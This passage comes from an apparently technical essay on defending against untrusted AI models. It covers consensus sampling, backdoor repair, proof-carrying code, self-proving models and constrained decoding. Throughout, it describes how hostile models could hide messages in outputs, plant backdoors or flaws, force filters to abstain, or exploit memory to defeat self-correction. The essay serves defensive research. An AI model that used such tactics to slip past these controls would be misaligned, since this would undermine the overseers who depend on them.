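Δ is the overlap between the models, which equals 1 minus their total variation distance. The minimum is never larger than either probability, so *p*(*y*) is at most 1/Δ times the probability under either model. The combined model therefore copies a work at most 1/Δ times as often as a model that never saw it. Suppose each model recites a different memorised work half the time and otherwise draws from a distribution that both share. Then Δ is 0.5, and the combined model recites neither work.

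A second version draws outputs from any ordinary model and rejects those that are far more probable under that model than under at least one of the two comparison models. Vyas and colleagues tested it on an image model whose training data contained many copies of two pictures. The filter rejected 3.5% of the model's images, and none of 2,000 released images was a copy of either picture.

### Consensus sampling

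In the copyright setting, one developer trains both models and neither is hostile. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) extends the method to groups in which some models may be hostile and nobody knows which. It addresses harms that inspecting an output may not reveal, such as messages hidden in pictures and flaws planted in code. A model that hides a message in a picture gives that exact picture a much higher probability than an honest model would, so comparing the models' probabilities can reveal the problem even when inspecting the picture does not.

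The filter must draw outputs from each model and compute the probability that each model gives to any output. For a language model, that probability is the product of the probabilities of successive tokens, which many commercial services do not disclose. If a model reasons in hidden text before it answers, the probability of the answer is a sum over every possible line of reasoning, which is impractical to compute.

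The designer specifies the number of models *k*, the number *s* assumed to be safe, and the maximum number of rounds *R*. For each prompt, the filter works as follows:

1. It picks one of the *k* models at random and draws an output *y* from it.
2. It computes the probability that each model gives to *y* and sorts these *k* numbers.
3. It releases *y* with a probability equal to the average of the *s* smallest numbers divided by the average of all *k*.
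4. If it does not release *y*, it starts again from step 1. After *R* failed rounds it abstains.

If all models give *y* the same probability, the ratio is 1 and the filter always releases *y*. If at least *s* models could never have produced *y*, the ratio is 0.

Let *g*(*y*) be the average of the *s* smallest probabilities that the models assign to *y*. The filter draws *y* with probability equal to the average over all *k* models, and step 3 accepts it with probability equal to *g*(*y*) divided by that average. Multiplying the two gives *g*(*y*), the probability that the filter releases *y* in any round that takes place.

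Now let *U* be any set of unsafe outputs and *J* any group of *s* models. The average of the *s* smallest numbers can't exceed the average over *J*. Adding up over the outputs in *U* and over at most *R* rounds gives

Pr[the filter releases an output in *U*] ≤ *R* Σ<sub>*y* ∈ *U*</sub> *g*(*y*) ≤ *R* · (1/*s*) Σ<sub>*j* ∈ *J*</sub> *p*<sub>*j*</sub>(*U*).

If *J* contains the *s* safest models, this means the filter's risk is at most *R* times their average risk. The filter needs no information about which models these are or which outputs are unsafe.

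This robustness is probabilistic. If the safe models never produce an unsafe output, neither does the filter, but it may multiply any risk they do have by up to *R*. In a 2025 talk, also titled *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Adam Kalai said that today's models might have a 5% chance of being jailbroken. With an *R* of 10, the bound would be 50%, which is hardly useful. The method suits harms that a safe model would almost never cause, such as encoding one particular secret in a picture.

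### Two cases with three models

The filter releases an output in a given round with probability *Z* = Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *g*(*y*), so it abstains with probability (1 − *Z*)<sup>*R*</sup>. In an example with *k* = 3 and *s* = 2, two safe models each give outputs *a* and *b* a probability of 0.5, and a hostile model always produces *u*.

| Output | Safe model 1 | Safe model 2 | Hostile model | Average of the two smallest |
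|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| *b* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| *u* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Here *Z* = 0.5 and the filter never releases *u*. With five rounds it abstains with probability 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 3%.

If the two safe models overlap, the hostile model can't force the filter to abstain every time. Whatever probabilities it reports, the two smallest probabilities for each output add up to at least the smaller of the safe models' two, so *Z* is at least half the safe models' overlap. With an overlap of 0.2, the chance of abstaining is at most 0.9<sup>*R*</sup>, which falls below 10% after 22 rounds. Kalai and colleagues prove a similar bound for larger groups with a safe majority. The risk bound holds even without a safe majority, but the hostile models may then be able to force the filter to abstain.

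Suppose no two of the three models ever produce the same output. Every output then has probability zero under two of them, so *Z* = 0 and the filter always abstains, however many rounds it has. This makes it safe but useless, even if both safe models would have given excellent answers.

Extra rounds reduce safety by less than a factor of *R*. The exact worst-case factor is (1 − (1 − *Z*)<sup>*R*</sup>)/*Z*, which never exceeds 1/*Z*. In the first case, five rounds give a factor of 1.94 instead of 5.

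No rule achieves a better trade-off between this factor and how often it abstains. With unlimited rounds, the filter releases *y* with probability *g*(*y*)/*Z*, and its factor is 1/*Z*. Any other rule that never abstains must release some output *y* with probability greater than *g*(*y*)/*Z*. If that *y* is harmful, and the *s* models least likely to produce it are the safe ones, the rule's risk is more than 1/*Z* times theirs. Abstaining part of the time reduces the risk only in proportion to how often the rule abstains. A designer who knew which models to trust could do better, but the theorem assumes that nobody knows this.

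The same algorithm limits how much information hostile models can hide in an answer. Kalai and colleagues show that its results have the same distribution as those of a procedure that first draws *R* outputs from the safe models alone. In that procedure, the hostile models can influence only which of these outputs the filter releases, or whether it abstains. These *R* + 1 options can carry at most log<sub>2</sub>(*R* + 1) bits, which is three bits for seven rounds (*R* = 7).

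### How much do real models overlap?

Kalai and colleagues first tested the algorithm on random strings of 64 bits. One safe source made each bit 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the other made each bit 1 with probability 0.52. Their output distributions overlap by about 87%. A hostile source fixed up to 16 secret positions to encode a message. In 20,000 trials for each setting, the algorithm suppressed longer messages more strongly. It could do little about a one-bit message, because a random string contains it half the time.

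The second test used images. A hostile source hid a fictitious 20-digit card number in each picture it made with the model Janus-Pro-7B, and a decoder recovered the number from all 150 pictures. Both safe sources used the same model without hiding a message, so they overlapped completely, and the theory predicts *Z* = 0.5, as in the first worked case.

| Rounds | Predicted abstention | Abstention on 30 prompts |
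|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 37% |
| 2 | 25% | 23% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 10% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 0% |

The filter released no picture with a hidden number, whereas choosing a source at random would release one a third of the time. This confirms that the algorithm works as designed, but the test avoids the main difficulty by using the same model twice.

The best measurements for models trained on different data come from Vyas and colleagues, who trained pairs of language models on separate parts of one dataset. The models' next-token predictions typically overlapped by about 70% at 125 million parameters and 85% at 350 million. Small differences at each token multiply over a long answer, so whole answers overlap less.

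Their data give a rough upper bound on the overlap. The minimum of two probabilities is at most the square root of their product, and if every token behaves like the average one, the sums of these square roots multiply from token to token. For the larger pair, the sum is at most about 0.98 per token, so the overlap is at most 13% for a 100-token answer and about two in a billion for a 1,000-token answer. With a hostile third model that never produces any of the shared answers, the filter would need hundreds of millions of rounds to have a 50% chance of releasing a 1,000-token answer.

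Those models are tiny by current standards, and overlap per token rose with size, so newer ones may do better. Kalai and colleagues also point out that a good model continues in whatever style a text has already adopted, which limits how far differences accumulate. Still, they regard low overlap as a central limitation and suggest several ways to increase it:

- Restrict the form of the answer. For yes-or-no decisions, overlap is the same as agreement.
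- Let a small, trusted model write the answer, with short hints from the large models.
- Multiply the release probability by 2<sup>*L*</sup>, up to a maximum of 1. The filter then abstains far less often, but the bound on its risk also grows by a factor of 2<sup>*L*</sup>.

The database company could restrict the form of the outputs by asking three agents to choose one of its standard reports instead of writing their own queries. Trustworthy agents would often choose the same report, so the filter would rarely abstain. But the reports answer only 30% of the staff's questions, so the agents could no longer help with the other 70%.

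Any filter of this kind also rejects a brilliant answer that only one model could have produced. Kalai and colleagues accept this loss because the outstanding model could be the hostile one. Their example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the US standards agency NIST adopted. It seemed the most elegant option, but years later it turned out to contain a backdoor from the National Security Agency.

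### Always giving an answer

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that frequent abstention makes consensus sampling impractical for ordinary work such as medicine or programming. Its alternative, reliable consensus sampling, runs the same *R* rounds but records the rejected outputs. If every round fails, the algorithm takes up to *s* of the outputs that came closest to acceptance. For each one, it adds up the *k* − *s* largest probabilities that the models gave that output, then releases the output with the highest total.

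The risk bound then gains an extra term, (1 − *Z*)<sup>*R*</sup> times the chance that this last step releases something unsafe. The proof treats this term as negligible for large *R*, which requires *Z* > 0. The second worked case has a safe majority but *Z* = 0, so a safe majority does not guarantee this, contrary to *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*.

In that case the last step can make the method release the hostile model's output more often than picking a model at random would. Suppose the hostile model always produces *u* and the safe models spread their probability over many outputs. With two rounds, the method rejects both candidates and then releases the one with the highest probability under any single model. That is *u* whenever either draw came from the hostile model, which happens 5/9 of the time, compared with a third of the time if one of the three models were picked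 at random. Even in the first worked case, all five draws are *u* about 0.4% of the time, and the method must then release *u*.

The experiments used distributions based on three Qwen models, with simulated hostile models. The "safe rate" is the share of cases in which the released answer came from a safe model, so abstentions lower it. In the cases that are neither safe nor abstentions, the released answer came from a hostile model.

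| Setting | Consensus sampling: safe model | Consensus sampling: abstains | Consensus sampling: hostile model | Reliable version: safe model | Reliable version: hostile model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe majority | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% | 82.9% | 17.1% |
| Half the models hostile | 15.8% | 72.5% | 11.7% | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| Hostile models collude | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% | 67.9% | 32.1% |

The reliable version releases far more answers from safe models, but also more from hostile ones in every setting. It is the better choice when an answer is needed every time and a bad one does limited damage. The original is safer when a bad answer could contain a planted security flaw, because abstaining does little harm compared with releasing the flaw.

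A feedback procedure can reduce the risk over time. When someone later finds that a released answer was unsafe, the procedure excludes from similar tasks the model that gave that answer the highest probability. The procedure identified hostile models correctly about 90% of the time. It helps only with harms that people eventually discover, whereas the original method was meant for harms that they may never discover.

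### Shared failures and repeated calls

All these guarantees assume that enough models are safe on the given prompt. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks. With three models and *s* = 2, an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in two of them. A jailbreak doesn't require tampering with the models, and some jailbreaks work on many models.

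Evidence from a related defence suggests that using a group of models stops many such attacks, but not all. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) tested attacks on language models that judge other models' answers. The attacks succeeded 73.8% of the time against the most vulnerable judge and 19.3% of the time against a committee of seven different models.

Developers can make shared failures less likely by training the models on different data with different methods, but this also tends to reduce the overlap between their outputs. Three copies of one model overlap completely and never abstain, but are no safer than one copy. Developers need models that fail in different ways but still tend to write the same answers, which is easier for a short factual reply than for a long program.

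The risk bound also applies to only one answer at a time. If the safe models produce an unsafe output once in a million answers and the filter uses five rounds, the bound is five in a million per answer. Over 200,000 answers, the bounds add up to 1 and guarantee nothing. Leakage also accumulates. The card number in the image test takes 67 bits, so a hostile model leaking three bits per answer might reveal it in 23 answers. The theorem gives no protection against harm that results only from combining individually harmless answers, because it classifies each output separately as safe or unsafe.

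## Repairing outputs or demanding a proof

A consensus filter gives no answer when its models rarely overlap. If the task has enough mathematical structure, a filter can do better with a single untrusted model. It can combine several of the model's answers into one that is almost certainly right, even though some are wrong. Or it can require a proof with every answer and reject any answer whose proof fails.

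### Correcting a program with its own answers

Suppose a program *P* should compute *f*(*x*) = 3*x* mod 101, the remainder when 3*x* is divided by 101. *P* is wrong on 5 of its 101 possible inputs, and nobody knows which. A user needs *f*(17), which is 51, but 17 may be one of the five.

The user picks a random number *r* from 0 to 100 and computes *P*(17 + *r*) − *P*(*r*), with all arithmetic modulo 101. If both answers are right, the result is 3(17 + *r*) − 3*r* = 51. For example, if *r* = 40, the program returns 70 for 57 and 19 for 40, and the difference is 51.

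A try can fail only if *r* or 17 + *r* is one of the five bad inputs. Each of these happens for five values of *r*, so at most 10 of the 101 values spoil the try. The user makes 15 tries, with a new *r* each time, and takes the majority answer. That answer can be wrong only if at least eight tries fail, which has a probability of at most

Σ<sub>*k*=8</sub><sup>15</sup> C(15, *k*) (10/101)<sup>*k*</sup> (91/101)<sup>15−*k*</sup> ≈ 0.00003,

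or about 3 in 100,000.

Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld published this method in 1993. They combined the corrector with a tester, which first checks that the program is right on most inputs (Warmbrand, 2003, *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*). Here the tester could draw random numbers *x* and *y* and check that *P*(*x*) + *P*(*y*) = *P*(*x* + *y*) and that *P*(*x* + 1) = *P*(*x*) + 3. These checks need no list of correct answers.

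The method works on any input, even one that the program always gets wrong. Suppose 17 is such an input and a user asks only about 17. The program's error rate rises from 5% to 100%. The total variation distance between this user's questions and uniformly random ones is 100/101, so the general bound on the damage from such a change is nearly useless. The corrector's error rate stays at 3 in 100,000, because it runs the program on *r* and 17 + *r*, each of which is uniformly random whatever the user asks.

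The corrector's guarantee covers only programs that are right on most inputs, so it doesn't exceed the general limit on what a filter can guarantee for every proposer. Their error rate must be below a quarter, since otherwise half of the tries could fail.

The program must also answer each query without using the others. It can't learn anything about 17 from 57 alone, but it can from 57 and 40 together. A hostile program that remembers its first query can subtract the second to find 17. If it returned 70 for the first query, it can then return 70 − *t* for the second, which makes the result *t*, for any *t* it likes. All 15 tries would give the same wrong answer. To prevent this, the user has to run the program afresh for each query, with no memory and no channel between the runs. A language model that starts each query with an empty context can meet this condition, unless it runs as an agent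 that can save notes to a file.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to machine-learning models that may contain a backdoor, a hidden flaw that lets the developer control certain outputs. In one example, a tax authority buys a model that flags suspicious tax returns. The developer has built it to approve a fraudulent return if the taxpayer makes a small change to the address, such as writing "E" for "East", and can sell this trick to tax evaders. The model's average accuracy stays high, so an ordinary test doesn't reveal the backdoor.

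Searching a model for a backdoor may be hopeless. Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed in 2022 that an attacker can plant such backdoors in some models, under standard cryptographic assumptions. But Goldwasser and colleagues aim for a repair that works without finding the backdoor.

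Their definition of a secure repair starts with a source of clean models that the defender chooses, for instance the models that honest training would produce. For every suspect model that is accurate enough on average, the repaired model must be essentially the same as one from the clean source, so the backdoor has practically no influence on the result. The defender can check the suspect model's average accuracy on a random sample. The security assumption is that the true rule the model should have learned has a certain form and that the attacker has no control over it.

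Goldwasser and colleagues prove such results for three main kinds of rule. In the table, δ is the largest deviation from the clean prediction that the defender will accept.

| True rule is close to | The repair returns | Suspect model's error must be | Error after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Fourier-heavy function with threshold τ | A whole clean model | Of order τ² on average | Of order τ² on average |
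| A linear function of *n* variables | One prediction at a time | At most δ/(20*n*) on most inputs | At most δ on any input |
| A polynomial of degree *d* in *n* variables | One prediction at a time | At most δ/*O*(*nd*²)<sup>*d*</sup> on most inputs | At most δ on any input |

The last two guarantees can fail, but only with negligible probability.

A Fourier-heavy function, such as a shallow decision tree, takes yes-or-no inputs and is a weighted sum of simple patterns, none of which has a tiny weight. Each pattern records whether the number of yeses among certain inputs is odd or even. If the true rule is Fourier-heavy and the suspect model is accurate enough, every pattern in the rule also has a large weight in the model. A known algorithm finds these patterns by querying the model. The defender then estimates their weights from fresh data, so the new model takes only the choice of patterns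 from the suspect one.

Repairing a suspect model's outputs can take much less computation than training a new model. For rules of degree log<sub>2</sub> *n* in *n* variables, the repair takes polynomial time, while a standard method for learning from scratch takes time of order *n*<sup>log *n*</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup> steps with 1,000 variables. The repair requires the model to be wrong on at most about one input in *n*², or one in a million in this example.

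The simple shift from the first example fails for linear functions because their inputs come from a bounded region. Subtracting a random point from the input may give a point outside that region, where nobody has tested the model. Goldwasser and colleagues instead draw two points on a straight line through the input. The points depend on each other, but each on its own is uniformly random over the region, so the model is probably accurate at both. The repair fits a line to the two predictions, takes its value at the input, repeats this with new points and returns the median. A polynomial of degree *d* needs *d* + 1 points on the line.

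The extension magnifies errors because random points in many dimensions tend to lie far from the input and close to each other. In a 100-dimensional ball, half of all points lie more than 99% of the way from the centre to the surface. If the input is at the centre, the two points' distances from it typically differ by about 1%, so a small error in either prediction grows roughly a hundredfold when extended back to the input.

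Suppose a model predicts house prices from 100 variables and the defender wants every repaired prediction to be within $10,000 of the clean one. The theorem requires the suspect model to be within $5 on most inputs. The attacker can still choose where the prediction falls within the $10,000 margin. If the noise in the real data isn't malicious, a second method slows the growth of the error to about *n*<sup>0.9</sup>, or a factor of 63 before constants, and prevents the attacker from pushing the average prediction up or down. House data also violates the assumption that inputs are spread evenly over the region.

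Randomised smoothing, a common defence, also queries a model several times, but at points near the input. An attacker can corrupt that whole neighbourhood without noticeably lowering the model's average accuracy. Self-correction queries points from the whole region, so an attacker would have to corrupt much of the model to affect the result.

Nobody has shown that fraud detection or writing text follows rules of these kinds, and Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real models. It also isn't clear how often defending a model takes fewer resources than training a new one. The Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research, lists as a related central open problem whether there is a natural class of models that can be efficiently defended but not efficiently learned.

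### When repair is possible but detection is not

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares the two strategies. A defender trains a model, and an attacker then sends inputs designed to make it fail. Detection requires the defender to recognise and reject these inputs, while mitigation requires the defender to answer them correctly. Neither defence may reduce performance on ordinary inputs by much.

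Gluch and Goldwasser proved that, for classification, a defender can detect attacks exactly when it can repair the answers. If each input has only one correct label, a defender who can repair answers can compare the repaired label with the original, and a difference reveals the attack. This comparison fails for generative tasks, where many different answers can be correct. Two good summaries of a report rarely match word for word, so a difference between them isn't evidence of an attack.

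They then constructed a generative task for which mitigation works but detection is provably impossible, under strong but widely studied cryptographic assumptions. Mitigation needs far fewer examples than the original training, so the defender isn't just training a second model. They revised the paper with Anastasiia Struss in October 2026 under the title *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* The new version proves that a defence that does extra computation after receiving the input can be strictly stronger than any defence that publishes a fixed model.

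This does not contradict Ball and colleagues' theorem that filters restricted to certain edits fail for some models, because Gluch and Goldwasser show only that repair can succeed on one specially built task. So the failure of detection doesn't settle whether mitigation can work. Mitigation needs a repair that suits the task, and no such repair is known for most of what people ask language models to do.

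### Code that carries its own proof

Unlike self-correction, a filter that demands proofs can handle a program that adapts to earlier queries or is wrong most of the time. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) described such a system for operating systems that run programs from untrusted sources.

The operating system first publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only certain parts of memory. The program's supplier proves that the program obeys the policy and attaches the proof. When the program arrives, the operating system derives a logical formula from the code itself. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy. For every instruction that reads from memory, the formula includes the claim that the program may read that address. The operating system then checks that the attached proof proves this formula.

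In Necula's main example, a routine adds up the numbers in a list. It tests whether the list is empty before it reads the next item, and the proof uses this test to show that the item exists. If someone removes the test, the operating system derives a different formula and the old proof fails. If an attacker alters both the code and the proof, the new version will usually fail the check too, but any version that passes still obeys the policy.

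The operating system has to trust only its policy and the proof checker, whose core can fit into a couple of pages of code. It doesn't need to trust the supplier, the compiler or whatever found the proof. After the check, the supplied program can run at full speed. Necula tested this on packet filters, small programs that pick out the network messages an application wants. Demanding a proof made these filters more useful, because the proof-carrying versions ran ten times faster than equivalent filters in a standard system, which interpreted each filter and checked its memory accesses while it ran.

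The database company could use the same idea. Its new agent often creates temporary tables, so only 20% of its queries just read data, and only 19% of its results are useful. The company could relax the property to "the query leaves every stored record unchanged" and accept any query that comes with a proof of this. Suppose the agent can prove this for three quarters of the queries that the old filter blocked, and 95% of the accepted queries are useful. The useful share then rises to 0.95 × (20% + 60%) = 76%. An agent that can't write proofs would stay at 19% if the filter still passes plain reads, and neither agent could alter a record.

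The agent has to find a proof that its query is harmless, and the filter only has to check the proof, even when the query is complicated. But the filter will reject some harmless queries because the agent fails to find a proof. Necula regarded generating proofs as the hard part, especially finding the facts that stay true each time a loop repeats. He noted that a program's supplier can make the proof easier by adding run-time checks. He doubted that the approach would scale to programs of realistic size unless compilers produced the proofs.

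### Models that prove their own answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, extended the idea from programs to the answers of a trained model. For example, a model asked for the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 outputs 53, along with the equation 212 × 1 + 159 × (−1) = 53. A verifier checks the equation and checks that 53 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide the left side of the equation, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. No false answer can pass both checks. An answer of 106 fails because 106 doesn't divide 159, and an answer of 1 fails because every sum of whole-number multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53, so no such sum can equal 1.

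Some claims have no proof short enough to check in one go, so Amit and colleagues allow the verifier to ask the model a series of questions, which may be random. Let ⟨*V*, *P*⟩(*x*, *y*) be the verdict of verifier *V* after it questions prover *P* about the claim that *y* is the right answer to *x*. The verifier is sound with error *s* if

for every prover *P*, every *x* and every wrong *y*, Pr[⟨*V*, *P*⟩(*x*, *y*) = accept] ≤ *s*.

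This covers provers with unlimited computing power that know exactly how the verifier works and remember its earlier questions. Such a prover could have defeated the self-corrector. If one series of questions has *s* = ½, the verifier can run 20 series in a row and accept only if the model passes them all. This limits the error for each claim to 2<sup>−20</sup>, or about one in a million, so a filter that lets a hostile model retry a million times needs a smaller *s*. A formal proof checker that works correctly has no such error, however many attempts it allows.

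Usefulness depends on a different number, β. Amit and colleagues call a model β-self-proving if, on questions drawn from a given distribution, it produces an answer and convinces the verifier with probability at least β. Its answers are then correct with probability at least β − *s*. The paper contrasts β, an average for one model on one distribution, with soundness, which holds for every input and every prover. Its 2025 conference version is titled *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*.

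A change in the questions can change β but not *s*. Suppose a model proves 95% of its answers to familiar questions, and the total variation distance to the new questions is 0.78, as it was for the two database agents. The model might then prove as few as 17% of its answers to the new questions. A filter that releases only proven answers would abstain on the other 83%, including any that were correct. A hostile model could make the filter abstain on every question by offering no proofs.

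Amit and colleagues propose two ways to train self-proving models. In transcript learning, the model imitates recorded exchanges in which the verifier accepted. They prove that this yields a nearly fully self-proving model under simplifying assumptions that large neural networks may not satisfy. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model generates its own answers to the verifier's questions, and the algorithm updates the model only when the verifier accepts. This method needs no recorded exchanges, but the model must already succeed sometimes in order to learn. A designer can therefore begin with transcript learning and switch to reinforcement learning once the model finds some proofs. Further training of this kind could raise β on new questions if a verifier is available for them.

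### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Finding proofs has become much easier since Necula's paper. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) argued that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Claude wrote it in 11 days, largely on its own, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

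The following month, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a project closer to Necula's. With the company Theorem, Anthropic used Claude to prove security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first fixed bugs, including some that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). By comparison, experts took 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system.

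The libraries all came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running small test programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. Such testing can miss an input that triggers a crash. The proofs cover 239 of these test programs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they address whether each one exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They hold for every input under 64 megabytes, so an attacker gains no advantage by choosing an input within that limit.

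The guarantee covers code compiled for RISC-V processors, running in a mathematical model of the processor and Linux. Most phones and servers use other processors. The guarantee also covers only the parts of a library that the test program calls. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, note that a checked proof generally applies only to its own model and specification. They think the main difficulty has moved from finding proofs to choosing what to prove. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the field but also warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

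A filter for a hostile proposer therefore needs a specification that the proposer didn't write. If an agent chooses both the property and the proof, it can satisfy the checker by proving something trivial. In Necula's system, the operating system sets the policy and derives the formula, so the supplier can't choose what to prove.

Like the memory rule, which even an empty program satisfies, the no-crash property doesn't ensure that a program is useful. A model could repair a bug in an image library by making it reject every file, and the patch would satisfy the property. Someone must also check that the patched library still handles ordinary files correctly.

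Writing usefulness into the property to be proved is difficult. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, points out that a property has to be stated before it can be verified. TLA+, a language for specifying systems, can express "the system eventually gives an answer". But its formulas describe one run of a system at a time, so they can't express an average over many runs, such as a filter's utility.

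For software, one way around this is to require a proof that a new program gives the same output as an old one on every input. The new program is then as useful as the old one in everything but speed, whoever wrote it. As with Sha's two sorting programs, a hostile proposer can waste time but can't make the result worse. The method needs a program that already does the job, and no such program exists for most questions that people ask a language model.

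## Enforcing the property while a language model writes

For most questions, only the language model can supply a useful answer. A filter that rejects an answer can sample more from the model until one is valid, which is called rejection sampling. This preserves the relative frequencies of the model's valid answers, but it can be very slow. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), only 2 of Llama 3.1 8B's 500 attempts to write test files for the database program SQLite followed the prescribed format. At that rate, a filter would need about 250 attempts per valid file. A filter that intervenes while the model is writing can avoid most of this wasted work.

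### Masking and the distortion it causes

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the prompt and the text so far, and a program draws the next token from these probabilities. Constrained decoding adds a filter before the draw. The filter removes, or masks, every token after which no continuation could make the text valid, then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

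If the property is a grammar, such as the rules for a SELECT statement, a parser can work out which tokens to remove. According to *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025), the main complication is that the model's tokens don't match the grammar's units, so one token may contain half a keyword or parts of two. If the parser handles this correctly, every finished text is valid, whatever probabilities the model assigns. The model could still keep writing without finishing, so the filter needs a length limit at which it abstains.

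Although masking guarantees valid texts, they may be poor ones. In some database systems, a query that starts with WITH can go on either to read data or to delete it. Suppose the company's agent starts 90% of its queries with WITH and 10% with SELECT. After WITH, only 1% of its continuations are read-only, while after SELECT all of them are. Among the read-only queries that the agent writes unaided, the share that start with WITH is

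0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.009 / 0.109 ≈ 8%,

and the other 92% start with SELECT. Masking leaves the first step alone, because both words can lead to a valid query. So 90% of the queries still start with WITH, and the filter then forces each of them into a continuation that the agent would have chosen 1% of the time. If those forced queries are useless and the SELECT queries are useful, rejection sampling gives 92% useful results and masking gives 10%.

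Masking makes the smallest correction at each step without accounting for its effect on later steps. The filter that left the robot stuck in front of the round obstacle did the same.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, observed the effect in Mixtral. When they asked the model for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, it produced one about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that permits only 00000 and five-digit strings starting with 1. Under masking, only 30% of the strings ended in 1. Once the model had started with 0, the filter forced it to write 00000.

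The correct rule also takes the future into account. Let *v* be the probability that the model, writing on unaided, would end with a valid text. To reproduce the model's own distribution over valid texts, the filter should choose each token with probability proportional to

*P*(token | text so far) × *v*(text so far + token).

In the example, *v* is 0.01 after WITH and 1 after SELECT. Masking treats *v* as 1 whenever it is above zero. Computing *v* exactly requires adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations. This is impractical for a neural network, so researchers have looked for approximations.

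### Getting closer to the model's own distribution

Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, writes the first text with ordinary masking and records how much probability the mask removed at each step. It then lowers its estimates of *v* for every beginning of that text and uses the new estimates to write the next text. For example, if the mask removes 99% of the probability directly after WITH, ASAp detects this after writing a single query that starts with WITH, and the next query starts with WITH only 8% of the time.

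Real grammars have far more branches. ASAp eventually converges to the right distribution, but Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues note that this can take thousands of samples. On their SQLite task, 100 samples from ASAp were further from that distribution than samples from plain masking.

They proposed a method that improves one text step by step. It starts with a masked text *w*, cuts it at a random point and lets the model write a new ending under the mask. It then replaces *w* with the new text *w*′ with probability

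min{1, *P*(*w*′) *q*(*w* | *w*′) / (*P*(*w*) *q*(*w*′ | *w*))},

where *P* is the probability under the unmasked model and *q*(*w*′ | *w*) is the probability of proposing *w*′ when the current text is *w*. Every text along the way is valid, so the user can stop at any time, and more steps bring the distribution closer to the target. In the simplest version, which rewrites the whole text at each step, the share of queries that start with WITH would fall from 90% to 34% after ten steps and to 16% after 20.

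In tests on 36 tasks with Llama 3.1 8B, ten steps reduced the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, by an average factor of 2.1 to 5.1 compared with masking. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues also used the model's texts as starting inputs for a fuzzer, a program that tests software as OSS-Fuzz does. With the best version of their method, the fuzzer reached 33.7% of the branches in SQLite's code, compared with 28.3% for masking and 29.9% for ASAp. The version with the best coverage was not the one closest to the model's distribution, so closeness to it is only a rough guide to usefulness.

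Ten steps can take about ten times as much writing as one masked text. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid this extra writing by estimating *v* in advance. They draw 1,000 texts from the unconstrained model, label each as valid or invalid, and train a small predictor on the parser's state and the candidate token. While the model writes, the filter multiplies each permitted token's probability by the predicted *v*. The mask stays in place, so a bad prediction can make a text worse but not invalid.

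On average across 14 grammars for short logical expressions, this correction brought the distribution four to five times closer to the target than masking did. The simpler of the two main predictors took 2.5 seconds per text, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. On a full SQL grammar, ASAp needed about 84 minutes for one query, while the learned correction took three to four seconds. The SQL comparison covered only four database questions, and plain masking did best on the one that joined two tables. The distance measure covers only valid texts that the model wrote unaided, so it leaves out many of the improbable texts that masking forces the model to write.

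*GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model under the mask and rewards complete texts, much as the robots trained with their filters in place. The company's agent could learn to start with SELECT this way. All these methods depend on a grammar that suits the task. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that when the constraint fits the target language, it helps small models more than large ones.

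### Filtering by the chance of a safe ending

A parser can check whether text follows a grammar, but not whether an answer is harmful. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) replaces the parser with a value function *V*<sub>*t*</sub>, the probability that a response will end up safe if the model continues unaided after its first *t* tokens. *V*<sub>*t*</sub> plays the same role for safety as *v* does for grammar.

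Multiplying each token's probability by its value would give the model's own distribution over safe responses, but it would also alter many responses that were already safe. To avoid this, Einbinder and colleagues remove only tokens whose value is below a threshold *c* and keep the relative probabilities of the rest.

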